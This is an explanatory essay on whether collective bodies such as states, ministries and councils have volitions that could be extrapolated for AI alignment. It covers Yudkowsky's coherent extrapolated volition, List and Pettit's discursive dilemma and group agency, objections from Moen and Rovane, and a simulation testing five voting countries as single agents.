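# Whether States and Corporations Have Extrapolatable Volitions Apart from Their Members

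## Decisions, volitions and collective bodies

In writing on AI alignment, a person's volition is what they would want with better knowledge and more time to reflect, as distinct from what they decide now. Working out a volition is called extrapolation, or idealisation, and involves correcting a party's beliefs, reasoning or values in specified ways. Under some proposals, advanced AI would serve people's volitions instead of their literal instructions. These proposals are mostly about individual humans. But states and companies also build AI systems and give them aims, and it is much less clear whether they have volitions of their own or whether only the people in them do.

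The question becomes practical if two states agree to an AI merger, in which they replace their separate AI systems with one that pursues an agreed combination of their aims. Suppose their treaty commits the new system to each state's considered values rather than to the policy of the government that signed. The drafters then have to write down what those values are. The foreign minister could supply a list, but it would express the values of the minister or the cabinet. A poll would give citizens' current opinions, and the constitution records what some people agreed on long ago. Before choosing among these sources, the drafters would need to know whether a state has considered values of its own, apart from those of its members.

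### Fred and the ministry

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree. He distinguishes decision from volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. So although Fred's decision is for box A, his volition is for box B.

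Yudkowsky gives four ways of stating what goes wrong if a helper who knows better hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. And he would have asked for box B if he had known one plain fact. In Fred's case, all four descriptions point to box B, so the step from decision to volition is easy to miss.

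Suppose a health ministry, like Fred, has to choose between two options. It must stop an outbreak and can order one of two vaccines. It orders A, but only B works against the strain. Most people would agree that the ministry really wanted B, but Yudkowsky's four descriptions no longer fit equally well. Particular members of staff feel the disappointment, and some may not feel it at all. The ministry may have a new minister and new senior officials by the time the failure is clear, so the choice may be reviewed by people who didn't make it. The description of the goal fits better, since the ministry has a mandate and its minutes record why it ordered A. Yet the minister may have backed A because the factory is in her district, and the finance officers because it was cheap, while the scientific advisers thought it would work. If they all learned the truth about the strain, the advisers would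 switch to B, but the finance officers might not. What the ministry would have chosen therefore depends on who learns the truth and who makes the final decision.

That case is still easy because only one fact is missing. Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of an AI to be. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would give different answers. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". He calls self-contradiction "muddle", as in someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. A ministry can have all three problems, and its membership can also change. Twenty years of reflection would greatly change Fred, but a ministry might have none of its original staff left by then.

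Yudkowsky also warns that calling a procedure an extrapolation does not make it one. Someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and announce the result as Fred's volition. That mistake would be harder to catch with a ministry, which could not object as Fred could. A program that had read all the ministry's files could print a list of considered values, and the list might look sensible even if it did not come from an extrapolation.

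### Three corrections and where they come from

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, sorts the corrections into three kinds. The first is more knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade. The second is more arguments. A man set on revenge against a family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. A campaigner who believes kindness motivates their wish to outlaw green shoes might drop the campaign after seeing how much of the motive is bitterness towards the people who wear them.

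More knowledge is the easiest idealisation to apply to a ministry, because its staff can be given a better briefing, and more self-control is the hardest. Arbital concedes that even in a person, self-control raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others. In a ministry, that question is an ordinary dispute about whether the finance officers may overrule the doctors, and anyone who settles it as part of the idealisation is taking a side in that dispute.

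Moral philosophers had used much the same corrections to say what is good for a person. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 trace the idea to at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Richard Brandt stated it more fully in 1979, in a theory based on the desires a person would have if fully informed. In the simplest version, something is good for you if your fully informed self would want it. This version fails in small cases. Looking up session times is good for someone who wants to see a film, but their fully informed self would already know the times and have no wish to look them up.

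Peter Railton's repair, in a 1986 paper quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), was to turn the ideal self into an adviser. The adviser, A+, is a person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information about A's own make-up and circumstances added. The advice is what A+ would want A to want, given that A has to live in A's actual position. Theories of this kind are called ideal-adviser theories.

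David Lewis and Michael Smith are often grouped with these philosophers, though their subject was wider than a person's good. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Lewis (1989) defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and Smith (1989) offered a related theory of moral rightness. Lewis listed five questions that his definition leaves open, including who "we" are, which the drafters of the treaty also face.

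David Enoch (2005) challenges the whole practice of idealizing wants. People change a watch's batteries to make it show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. But if a person's wants are what make things good for that person, improved wants have nothing to be more accurate about, and it is hard to see why anyone should improve them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) answers that information lets a person's wants respond to the options as they would really be. A careful taster cleans the palate between ice creams to taste each flavour properly, without assuming that there is a correct favourite. This seems a good answer for beings that have experiences. A ministry can be wrong about what a vaccine will do, so better information is of some use to it, but it may not experience its options at all. If so, the part of Sobel's answer that rests on experience applies only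 to the people who work there.

### Whether a person has one ideal self

The philosophical literature raises doubts about extrapolating the volitions of persons as well as those of collective bodies. In an objection that crazy88 and Muehlhauser present as "too many voices", David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person's outlook changes over time, so the outlook of the fully informed version will change too. The person then has a series of fully informed advisers, who may disagree. Picking one (the ideal self of next March, say) looks arbitrary, combining them requires a rule for trading one adviser's wishes against another's, and the hope that they would all agree needs its own argument.

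Connie Rosati made a related point in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is different, because eating one does not give you new tastes.

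Norlin thinks the problem is the demand for full information. Rosati might be able to accept a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply instead that a philosopher who defines a person's good needs a clear and plausible answer in every case, but an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what someone values. For that purpose they borrow a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which many simulated versions of the person are extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade in a parliament. They admit that the choice of members matters, since if most of the possible versions went mad, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly mad too. A commenter on their post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, asks why a parliament should settle matters within one person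 when it is not accepted as a final solution between people. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, raises another possibility, that two lives are not comparable when the well-informed selves disagree about them.

The parliamentary reply is probably good enough for its intended purpose, but it makes a person's volition depend in part on who gets a seat and how the votes count, and somebody has to decide both. Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *On the limits of idealized values*. He argues that idealisation does not give a person a privileged standard, and that one must partly choose which hypothetical selves to treat as authoritative.

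This helps the case for collective volitions in one respect. If extracting Fred's volition may take a voting procedure, we can't dismiss a state's volition merely because it would take one too. But the rival Freds are all versions of one man bargaining about his own life, while a bargain among the different people in a state may leave some better off and others worse off.

### Group agents

Only some collections of people are candidates for having a volition of their own. When rain starts and everyone in a park runs for the same shelter, each person has a belief and an aim, but the crowd has no aim of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* gives a test that excludes such a crowd. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that, under this test, an agent must have representational states, such as beliefs; motivational states, such as desires or preferences;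 and a capacity to process these states and act on them. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient, so a group that meets all three is a group agent.

The test concerns how a thing functions, not whether it has a brain or feelings. The health ministry seems to pass. Its official estimate of the infection rate works as a belief, its mandate works as an aim, and its departments act on both by ordering vaccine. List and Pettit count companies, trade unions, governments, parties, churches and universities as group agents. Pettit (2023) includes states and distinguishes further elements of group agency, including an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment, both of which a state needs to sign treaties. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes the position as holding that groups can be agents over and above their members, while group agency keeps "individualistic"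 foundations.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* collects several counterexamples, many from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, to the idea that a group's beliefs, such as the ministry's, are just shorthand for the beliefs of its members. In one, a company sets up a committee on office dress and another on the telephone system, and by coincidence they have the same members. Every member thinks spandex unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so. The dress committee may believe this while the telephone committee has no view. In another example, a group of politicians votes under pressure from constituents for a ban that none of them personally supports, and people ascribe support for the ban to the group.

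Sceptics can reply that such talk is a useful fiction. The encyclopedia responds that courts and the public hold companies responsible for what they intend, and that ascribing attitudes to groups helps to predict what the groups will do. John Searle accepts that there are collective intentions but places all of them in individual brains. The committee example is hard to explain if a group's belief is just a count of its members' beliefs. It is weaker evidence for a volition, because a committee can hold a view on spandex even if there is no fact about what it would think after ten more years of deliberation.

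The same examples show why one has to distinguish a collective body from its members, its officials and its founders. A state's members are its citizens, its officials are the people who currently hold office and speak for it, and its founders are the people who set it up and wrote its first rules. Each group can want something the others do not, and the state can outlast everyone in all three. In an AI merger, the officials negotiate, so their own wishes are the most likely to be mistaken for the state's.

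### Three views and three questions

People who want to extrapolate a state can mean quite different things by it, and the vaccine order brings out the differences.

On the members-only view, only individuals have volitions. Extrapolating a body means extrapolating each member's volition and aggregating the results by some rule. For the ministry, this means asking what each person concerned would want if they knew about the strain. A defender of this view has to say who counts as a member (the staff, or the public they serve) and which aggregation rule to use.

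The group view holds that some bodies have attitudes of their own that one can idealise directly. The ministry aims to stop the outbreak, but its estimate of vaccine A is false. If the estimate were corrected, the ministry would choose B, regardless of what the finance officers would have liked. This method is straightforward when a body has one aim, but when its aims conflict, the group view needs an account of how the body itself would weigh them.

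On the procedural view, a body's volition is whatever its own decision procedure would produce under better conditions. If the ministry met again with the right laboratory report and enough time to read it, the minister and the finance officers might still have the votes to choose A. A body can also use its procedure to change the procedure's own rules, so a defender of this view has to say which rules stay fixed while the body reflects.

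Each view involves commitments on three separate questions: whether the body has attitudes of its own, whether there is a fact about how it would revise them, and whether the result has a claim on anyone. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A ministry might have a definite policy today but no definite answer to what it would conclude after long reflection, because that would depend on whom it hires. A smuggling ring might be a group agent with stable, well-informed aims, and nobody would owe it any help in achieving them.

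A claim to follow someone's volition over their stated decision is hard to establish even for individuals. Yudkowsky advises against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests; between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. A ministry has no single person whose disagreement would settle it. If an extrapolation of the ministry's values contradicted the vote of every current official, their protest might be the ministry's own refusal, or it might be the objection of some people who work there.

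## A three-member council whose majorities contradict each other

A council of three people, A, B and C, must decide whether to merge its AI with a neighbouring power's. They agree that the council should merge (r) if and only if the other side will comply with the treaty (p) and a joint system would serve the council's own people (q). A believes both conditions hold and favours the merger. B trusts the other side to comply but doubts that a joint system would serve the people. C thinks it would serve them but expects the other side to cheat.

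| | p: the other side will comply | q: a joint system would serve the people | r: merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The council's majority judgments are inconsistent, even though each member's own judgments are consistent. By two votes to one, the council accepts p, accepts q, and rejects the merger, although the merger follows from p and q under the council's own test. This happens because A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and only A accepts both, so B and C vote against the merger.

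The mismatch can be more extreme. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Two of the three workers accept each condition, but each worker rejects a different one, so nobody favours the sacrifice.

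Legal scholars noticed the pattern first. In an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires that a valid contract existed and that the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges accepts each point, yet a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group whose members discuss connected questions and vote on them. Such a group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

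### What the theorem rules out

The obvious suspect is majority voting, but List and Pettit prove that a large class of other rules fails too. They consider any rule that takes each member's yes-or-no judgments on a set of linked propositions and returns a set of judgments for the group. The group has at least two members, and the propositions include at least p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". In the council's case r can stand in for "p and q", since everyone accepts the test. (Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem is about rankings of options.)

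List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments meet three standards of rationality, and they ask whether the group's can meet them as well:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition, the set contains either the proposition or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the set never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** the set contains every proposition under consideration that follows logically from the others in it.

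They then place three conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the members trade judgments with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

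The theorem is that no rule meets all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. It covers simple majorities, two-thirds majorities, unanimity and rules that favour minorities.

The council's votes are enough to prove the theorem for three members. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two (B and C) accept "not both p and q", so the rule must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "p and q" entails p, which it has not accepted either.

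The proof extends to any larger odd number of members. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, and each pair gives one more supporter to each of the three propositions. For an even number of members, the proof uses a tie. If as many members accept "p and q" as reject it, the rule must accept both the proposition and its negation, or neither.

List and Pettit regard universal domain as hard to dispute and anonymity as compelling, but they concede that systematicity is demanding. A council might well think that whether a neighbour will cheat and whether to merge are different sorts of questions, and that it can settle them in different ways without being unfair to anyone.

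### Ways out for the council

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of the conditions or standards. It can give up universal domain if its members can be ordered so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. Suppose B comes to doubt that the other side will comply. A then accepts everything, C accepts only q and B accepts nothing, so the order A, C, B meets this requirement. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the judgments of the person in the middle, here C, whose judgments are consistent. Discussion might bring a group's views into such an order, but no ordering works for the council's current views.

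If the council gave up anonymity, it could adopt its chair's judgments whenever the majorities conflict. List and Pettit think that directors have roughly this authority in many companies, unless the shareholders revolt. The council could instead give up completeness and accept only what a large enough majority supports. For three propositions, that majority must be more than two-thirds, so all three members would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any of the propositions, so the council would have no view on p, q or the merger. It could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from what it accepts, but List and Pettit doubt that such judgments could guide action.

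The council's remaining option is to drop systematicity by treating some questions as prior to others. Under a premise-based procedure, it votes on p and q and derives r from the results. Both conditions pass, so it merges, although two of its three members think it should not. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes on r directly, and the merger fails. The council must then give up p, q or both to stay consistent, and the vote on r does not settle which. A distance-based rule picks the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total differences from the members' votes. Here it produces a tie, because accepting everything, accepting only p and accepting only q each differ from those votes in four places.

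Logic alone doesn't make p and q the premises. One member may take compliance and benefit as evidence for merging. Another may be more confident that merging would be a mistake than that either condition holds, and conclude that one of the conditions must fail. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which propositions are the premises, so a group can't always count on agreement about what to vote on first. A treaty drafter who wants to know what the council thinks about merging therefore needs to know the council's rules as well as its members' opinions.

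### Whether the council has judgments of its own

Suppose the council adopts the premise-based procedure and accepts the merger. Someone who knew only what the three members thought about merging would have predicted a refusal. A second council whose members held the same views would refuse if it used the conclusion-based procedure. These cases are central to List and Pettit's argument that a group's attitudes can be its own. For a group to be reliably rational, its judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition.

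The council's judgments can still depend completely on its members and how they are organised. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes supervene on facts about the members and their organisation, meaning that the attitudes could not differ unless those facts did. Once we know what A, B and C think about p and q, and which procedure they use, we can work out what the council thinks about r. The theorem rules out deriving the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question alone. It allows a more complicated function of the members' views on many questions at once, so it cannot show by itself that the council has a mind in any richer sense.

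The case is stronger for a group that has to act on its past decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September they vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority might prefer not to, but the party must either accept the cuts or revise something it has already announced. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by imposing reason at the level of the group. He calls such groups social integrates and thinks they are intentional subjects, and even institutional persons. If the council accepted p in spring and q in summer, its record would support the merger by autumn, and its officials might begin drafting a treaty that no majority had ever favoured.

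Before the council can keep its judgments consistent, somebody has to decide that it will. If the council decides, it seems to be an agent already, and if A, B and C decide, the agency at that point is only theirs. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, calls this a bootstrapping puzzle for Pettit's theory. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, suggests an answer by requiring only that individuals knowingly go along with a procedure and accept that others will play their parts in it. They may do so reluctantly, or just for a wage. On this account, three individuals could become a group agent by starting to follow a common procedure, without the council having chosen anything.

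### Voting with the result in mind

This assumes A, B and C vote according to their beliefs. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that they often have a reason not to. Suppose the council uses the premise-based procedure, and B and C care most about stopping the merger. B believes the other side will comply but votes no on p, because a yes would help the merger pass. C votes no on q for the same reason. Both conditions then fail two to one, so the merger fails and the procedure has no inconsistency to repair. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B and C would vote honestly against r, and the merger would also fail.

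Moen also considers members who care most about which reasons the group accepts. They have no motive to lie under the premise-based procedure, which approves the merger. Moen argues that under the conclusion-based procedure they would vote for r, so the merger would again be approved. This half of the argument is less persuasive. B would have to vote for a merger that B thinks is wrong, and could get p accepted only by helping to get q accepted, which B believes is false. Still, if Moen is right about both cases, the result depends on what the members care about, whichever procedure they use. Treating the council as an agent with its own way of forming judgments would then add nothing to the explanation.

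Strategic voting can also leave a group with a belief that all its members know to be false. In another of Moen's examples, a party will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause warming, that the cuts won't harm the economy and that they won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three members believe that emissions cause warming, but two of them oppose the cuts and vote against every premise to block them. The party therefore officially denies that emissions cause warming. List and Pettit count something as an agent partly because we can predict what it does by assuming that its beliefs are mostly true. Moen replies that to understand this party we have to look at why its members lied instead of at its beliefs.

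An extrapolation that started from the council's minutes would have the same problem. If B and C voted to block the merger, the minutes would record that the other side will cheat and that a joint system would not serve the people. Two of the three members privately reject the first judgment, and two reject the second.

List and Pettit knew about strategic voting. In 2007, Franz Dietrich and List had proved that, for linked questions, a rule that accepts every combination of views, gives rational results and responds sensibly to changes in votes can be immune to manipulation only if it is a dictatorship. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit propose working on members' motives instead. A group might develop an ethos in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real views, want one another's approval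 and get it for being honest. The last condition is doubtful when most members like what the dishonest voting achieved.

Pettit replies briefly in the 2023 paper that a group is autonomous in the sense that its members' views do not settle its judgments issue by issue. He says he never meant that autonomy takes power away from the members, who remain ultimately in charge. This answers the charge that he denied the members control, but he gives up any claim that the council controls A, B and C. His reply also does not refute Moen's prediction for small groups in which everyone knows how the others will vote, as the members of this council probably do. But the premise-based procedure is still part of the explanation, since B lies about p only because the procedure would turn a yes on p into support for the merger. Moen also accepts that the council's judgments stay consistent when its members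 vote strategically, so the objection bears more on whether those judgments are independent or true than on whether the council has judgments at all.

### Individual actions and pooled reasons

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, later described the dispute as a choice between real agents and fictions. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar position from the nature of action. He holds that only individuals are agents and that all actions are theirs. People who each do something are, in a thin sense, a group that does something together, but the group performs no action beyond theirs. When a newspaper reports that the council rejected the merger, three people voted, a clerk wrote down the result and an envoy stayed at home. Describing all this as one act by one agent is convenient, but on Ludwig's view it is only a manner of speaking.

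Pettit can accept nearly all of that description, since he and List don't believe in any group mind apart from organised individuals. In his 2023 paper, he stresses what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose strangers on a beach form a chain to save a drowning child. Nothing about them as a group settles what they would have done if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. But a company or a church has procedures for new situations, so there is a fact about how it would revise its attitudes, even after its staff had changed. Pettit adds that this fact is indeterminate in some ways and holds only for situations the group is organised to handle.

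Ludwig could reply that these are facts about which rules individuals would follow. That seems right, but the reduction then has to include the rules, which are what distinguish the council from the people on the beach. So his argument counts against a council that acts apart from its members, but much less against a stable pattern in how the council would revise its record. It does raise one problem for the group view, because if only the members have attitudes, an error in the record is always somebody's error, and the natural way to correct it is to correct that person.

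Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, thinks List and Pettit are right about group agents but wrong to start with voting and then correct its flaws. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, so their votes on other questions will be inconsistent. Rovane would start with what any rational agent does, which is to take everything it thinks into account and work out what would be best. Her model is the Manhattan Project, where Robert Oppenheimer told the scientists to pool their results and work out together what the findings meant, rather than come to meetings with conclusions to defend.

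If the council followed this advice, B would bring the reasons for doubting that a joint system would help, and C would bring the evidence that the other side cheats. All three would then weigh these considerations from the council's point of view, including ones that some of them would have ignored if deciding alone. Rovane concludes that while B is reasoning for the council, that part of B's thinking belongs to the council and not to B. She therefore rejects List and Pettit's assumption that human beings are natural persons who remain single agents whatever groups they join. In her view, agents come in different sizes, and it takes effort to create and maintain one of any size.

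List and Pettit had already dismissed a related idea, Elizabeth Anderson's suggestion that one person can have several identities, as "little short of comic". Rovane is right that this is not an argument. Pettit's 2023 paper moves towards Rovane on method. In what he calls a straw-vote procedure, members vote on each question and check the result against earlier votes. They provisionally adopt the result if it is consistent with those votes, and otherwise find the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to reject. A, B and C would discuss whether to give up p, q or their opposition to merging.

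Rovane wants more deliberation because it makes the group a real agent, but Moen regards deliberation as bargaining among individuals, so that its results reduce to what they express and no separate agent is needed. Which description fits probably depends on whether the members are willing to follow the shared reasons to a result they dislike, as three people might be. Rovane does not offer her account as a realistic model for most political decisions or for very large groups, and she thinks that the less a group fits it, the weaker the grounds for calling the group an agent. By that standard, a small cabinet is more plausibly an agent than the state it governs.

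### Correcting the members or correcting the record

Suppose the council's AI is to act on the council's volition. Its designers can correct the members' beliefs and then aggregate their judgments, or aggregate first and then correct the result. Assume that everyone votes honestly, that the council uses the premise-based procedure, and that the correction supplies plain facts without changing anyone's values.

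One of the facts is that the other side will comply, so p is true. The other fact is that the joint system's design leaves out flood forecasting. A accepts q, that the system would serve the people, because A thinks it would keep forecasting floods in their river valley, as the present system does. The council never voted on flood forecasting, and neither B nor C relied on it. C thinks the system would serve the people because it would improve their medical care, and C is right about that. A's error therefore removes A's reason for accepting q without showing that q is false.

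If the designers correct the members first, C learns that the other side will comply, and A gives up q.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrected | yes | no | no |
| B, corrected | yes | no | no |
| C, corrected | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

Now q fails by one vote to two, and the answer is not to merge. The majorities no longer conflict, so the conclusion-based procedure would give the same answer. Only C, who opposed the merger before, now supports it.

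If the designers aggregate first, they start from a record on which the council accepts p and q and therefore r, and they check that record against the facts. The other side will comply, so p stays. The record has no entry on flood forecasting to correct, and nothing the designers have learned shows that q is false, so q stays too and the answer is to merge. The AI gets opposite instructions depending on the order of the steps, although the three people and the two facts are the same.

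The difference arises because a vote records a judgment but not the grounds for it. A's yes to q counted towards the council's yes, but the record didn't show that A's answer rested on the flood forecasts. The procedure also matters. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the council would reject the merger and leave p and q open. If it then learned that p is true, it would have to reject q to stay consistent. It would reach the same judgments as the corrected members, although nobody had changed their mind about q along the way.

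### Asking the members again

A defender of the group view can object that the second method corrected the council badly. A sensible person who believes it has rained because the pavement is wet will reconsider on learning that somebody has just washed the street, even though this doesn't prove that it hasn't rained. Likewise, a well-idealised council would check the reasons for its yes to q. A would then withdraw their vote, q would fail by one to two, and both methods would give the same answer.

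This is a good reply, but it requires more than consistency. Pettit's straw-vote procedure would not reopen the question, because it calls for discussion only when votes conflict, and the council's acceptance of p, q and r is consistent. The reason for asking again has to come from the other part of List and Pettit's account, which requires an agent to be reliable about the facts. In their 2011 book, as Moen quotes it, they call members their group's "eyes and ears". So if A has misreported, the council has a reason of its own to reconsider.

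This may seem to concede the members-only view. If idealising the council always ends with putting the question to better-informed members, the record makes no difference to the result, and the designers could have started with the members. The objection is stronger if the review has no natural end. After checking A's grounds for q, the council could check B's and C's, then the grounds for those grounds, until it had corrected everything the three believe about the matter. Working group first would then give the same result as working members first, but more slowly.

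A change of membership shows that the two views can still differ. Suppose that A retires before anyone discovers the error, and D takes the seat. D has studied the design and accepts q because of the medical benefits. Now q passes with the votes of C and D, and the council merges. Correcting the three people who cast the original votes would still give a refusal. A defender of the members-only view can say that D is now the member whose volition counts, but then needs a rule about which people count and when. The council's constitution already provides such a rule by saying who sits on the council.

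The review can also be limited to what members know about the question. To find out whether q has good support, the council needs A's evidence about floods, but not what A would want after twenty years of reflection on how to live. If an engineer's report contains the same evidence, the council could consult that instead. Asking the members again is compatible with the group view as long as they serve only as sources of information, like a thermometer.

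That role is harder to keep to if the correction covers values as well as facts. Whether a joint system would "serve the people" depends partly on what counts as serving them. Suppose the council's charter defines this as fewer deaths from floods and disease. A, B and C can then report what they know, and the council can apply that standard even if all three would personally have chosen another. If the charter doesn't define it, each member has to rely on their own idea of a good life for the people. Asking them again under better conditions would then mean asking what they would value after reflection, and the only answer available on the group view would come from the members.

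## A simulation of five countries that tests whether each acts as one agent

An AI's designers could ask three council members for their reasons, but not the millions of people in a country, so they might have little to go on except what the country does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test based on behaviour. A group counts as an agent if treating it as a single chooser with a goal correctly predicts what it does, even after its members' preferences change. They tried the test on five simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute.

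### Prediction as a test of agency

The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* that Dennett thinks the stance is justified only if it gives us predictive power that no other strategy can. List and Pettit apply it to a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. An observer who assumes the robot wants the cylinders upright can predict what it will do when somebody knocks one over, without knowing anything about its circuits.

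Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, contrasts this view with functionalism, which treats beliefs and desires as internal states with particular causal roles. He prefers functionalism because two groups can have the same members at all times, as the committees on dress and telephones did. Their outward behaviour overlaps, but the members know which group decided what. This problem does not arise in the simulation, where each citizen belongs to only one country. It could arise for a real cabinet whose ministers also lead a party, since their actions may be evidence of either body's aims.

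Jørgensen and colleagues make the predictive test precise by describing a group twice. The detailed description includes every member, and the simple one replaces them with a single agent. A translation rule turns each change to the members into a change to the single agent. The simple description is accurate if each change and its translation always lead to the same behaviour.

Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes in response to some change elsewhere in the system. Without this condition, anything would count as an agent. For example, we could describe a rock as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and nothing the rock did would contradict that description.

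A group can pass the test with a goal that none of its parts has. In one common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims to get reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that does.

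Members can also share a goal without forming an agent. Suppose two departments each gain one point if both keep the old filing system, two points if both switch to a new one, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both would always switch. But if each department makes the best choice given the other's current one, they can get stuck with the old system, because neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, in their version of this example, the pair would count as one agent if each party chose assuming that the other would adapt. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another, even when they share a goal.

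### A thousand citizens

The five simulated countries have between 99 and 412 citizens each, and 1,000 in total. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. The first term rewards pollution at home, the second makes each extra unit worth less, and the third penalises the world total. The simulation draws *a*, *b* and *d* at random for each citizen. The experimenters then lower *a* by varying amounts, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and see how much each country pollutes.

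They repeat this under three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their utility functions, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly, which removes the incentive for strategic voting that Moen found in small councils, though Jørgensen and colleagues concede that VCG voting is unrealistic. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and that citizen's utility function determines the level.

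How a country responds to a change in one citizen's preferences depends on the rule it uses to decide. Suppose a country has three citizens who care only about pollution at home, have the same *b*, and would ideally choose levels of 1, 2 and 6. VCG voting gives 3, median voting gives 2, and a random dictator gives 1, 2 or 6. If a campaign then persuades the third citizen to want 3 instead of 6, VCG voting gives 2, median voting still gives 2, and a random dictator gives 1, 2 or 3.

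In the simple description, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Setting the derivative to zero gives the level it would choose:

*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

Only the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B* affect this choice. Multiplying *A*, *B* and *D* by ten would not change the country's behaviour, so we cannot infer from that behaviour how strongly the country wants anything compared with another country.

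To estimate a country's *D*/*B*, Jørgensen and colleagues change preferences only in the other countries and observe how that country responds to the new world total. They then train a neural network to map changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences to each country's *A*/*B*. This assumes that lowering citizens' *a* does not change the country's *D*/*B*, which is provably true under VCG voting but only a working assumption under the median rule. Because their method of estimating *D*/*B* would be biased under the random dictator rule, they instead use the average of the citizens' own ratios there, to give the model a better chance of succeeding.

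### How accurate the predictions were

The network trained on 1,000 sets of preference changes and then made predictions for 500 new ones. The baseline always predicts the original pollution levels or, for the random dictator, their average over many lotteries. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. For scale, citizens with average values of *a*, *b* and *d* would produce total world pollution of about 8.

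| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

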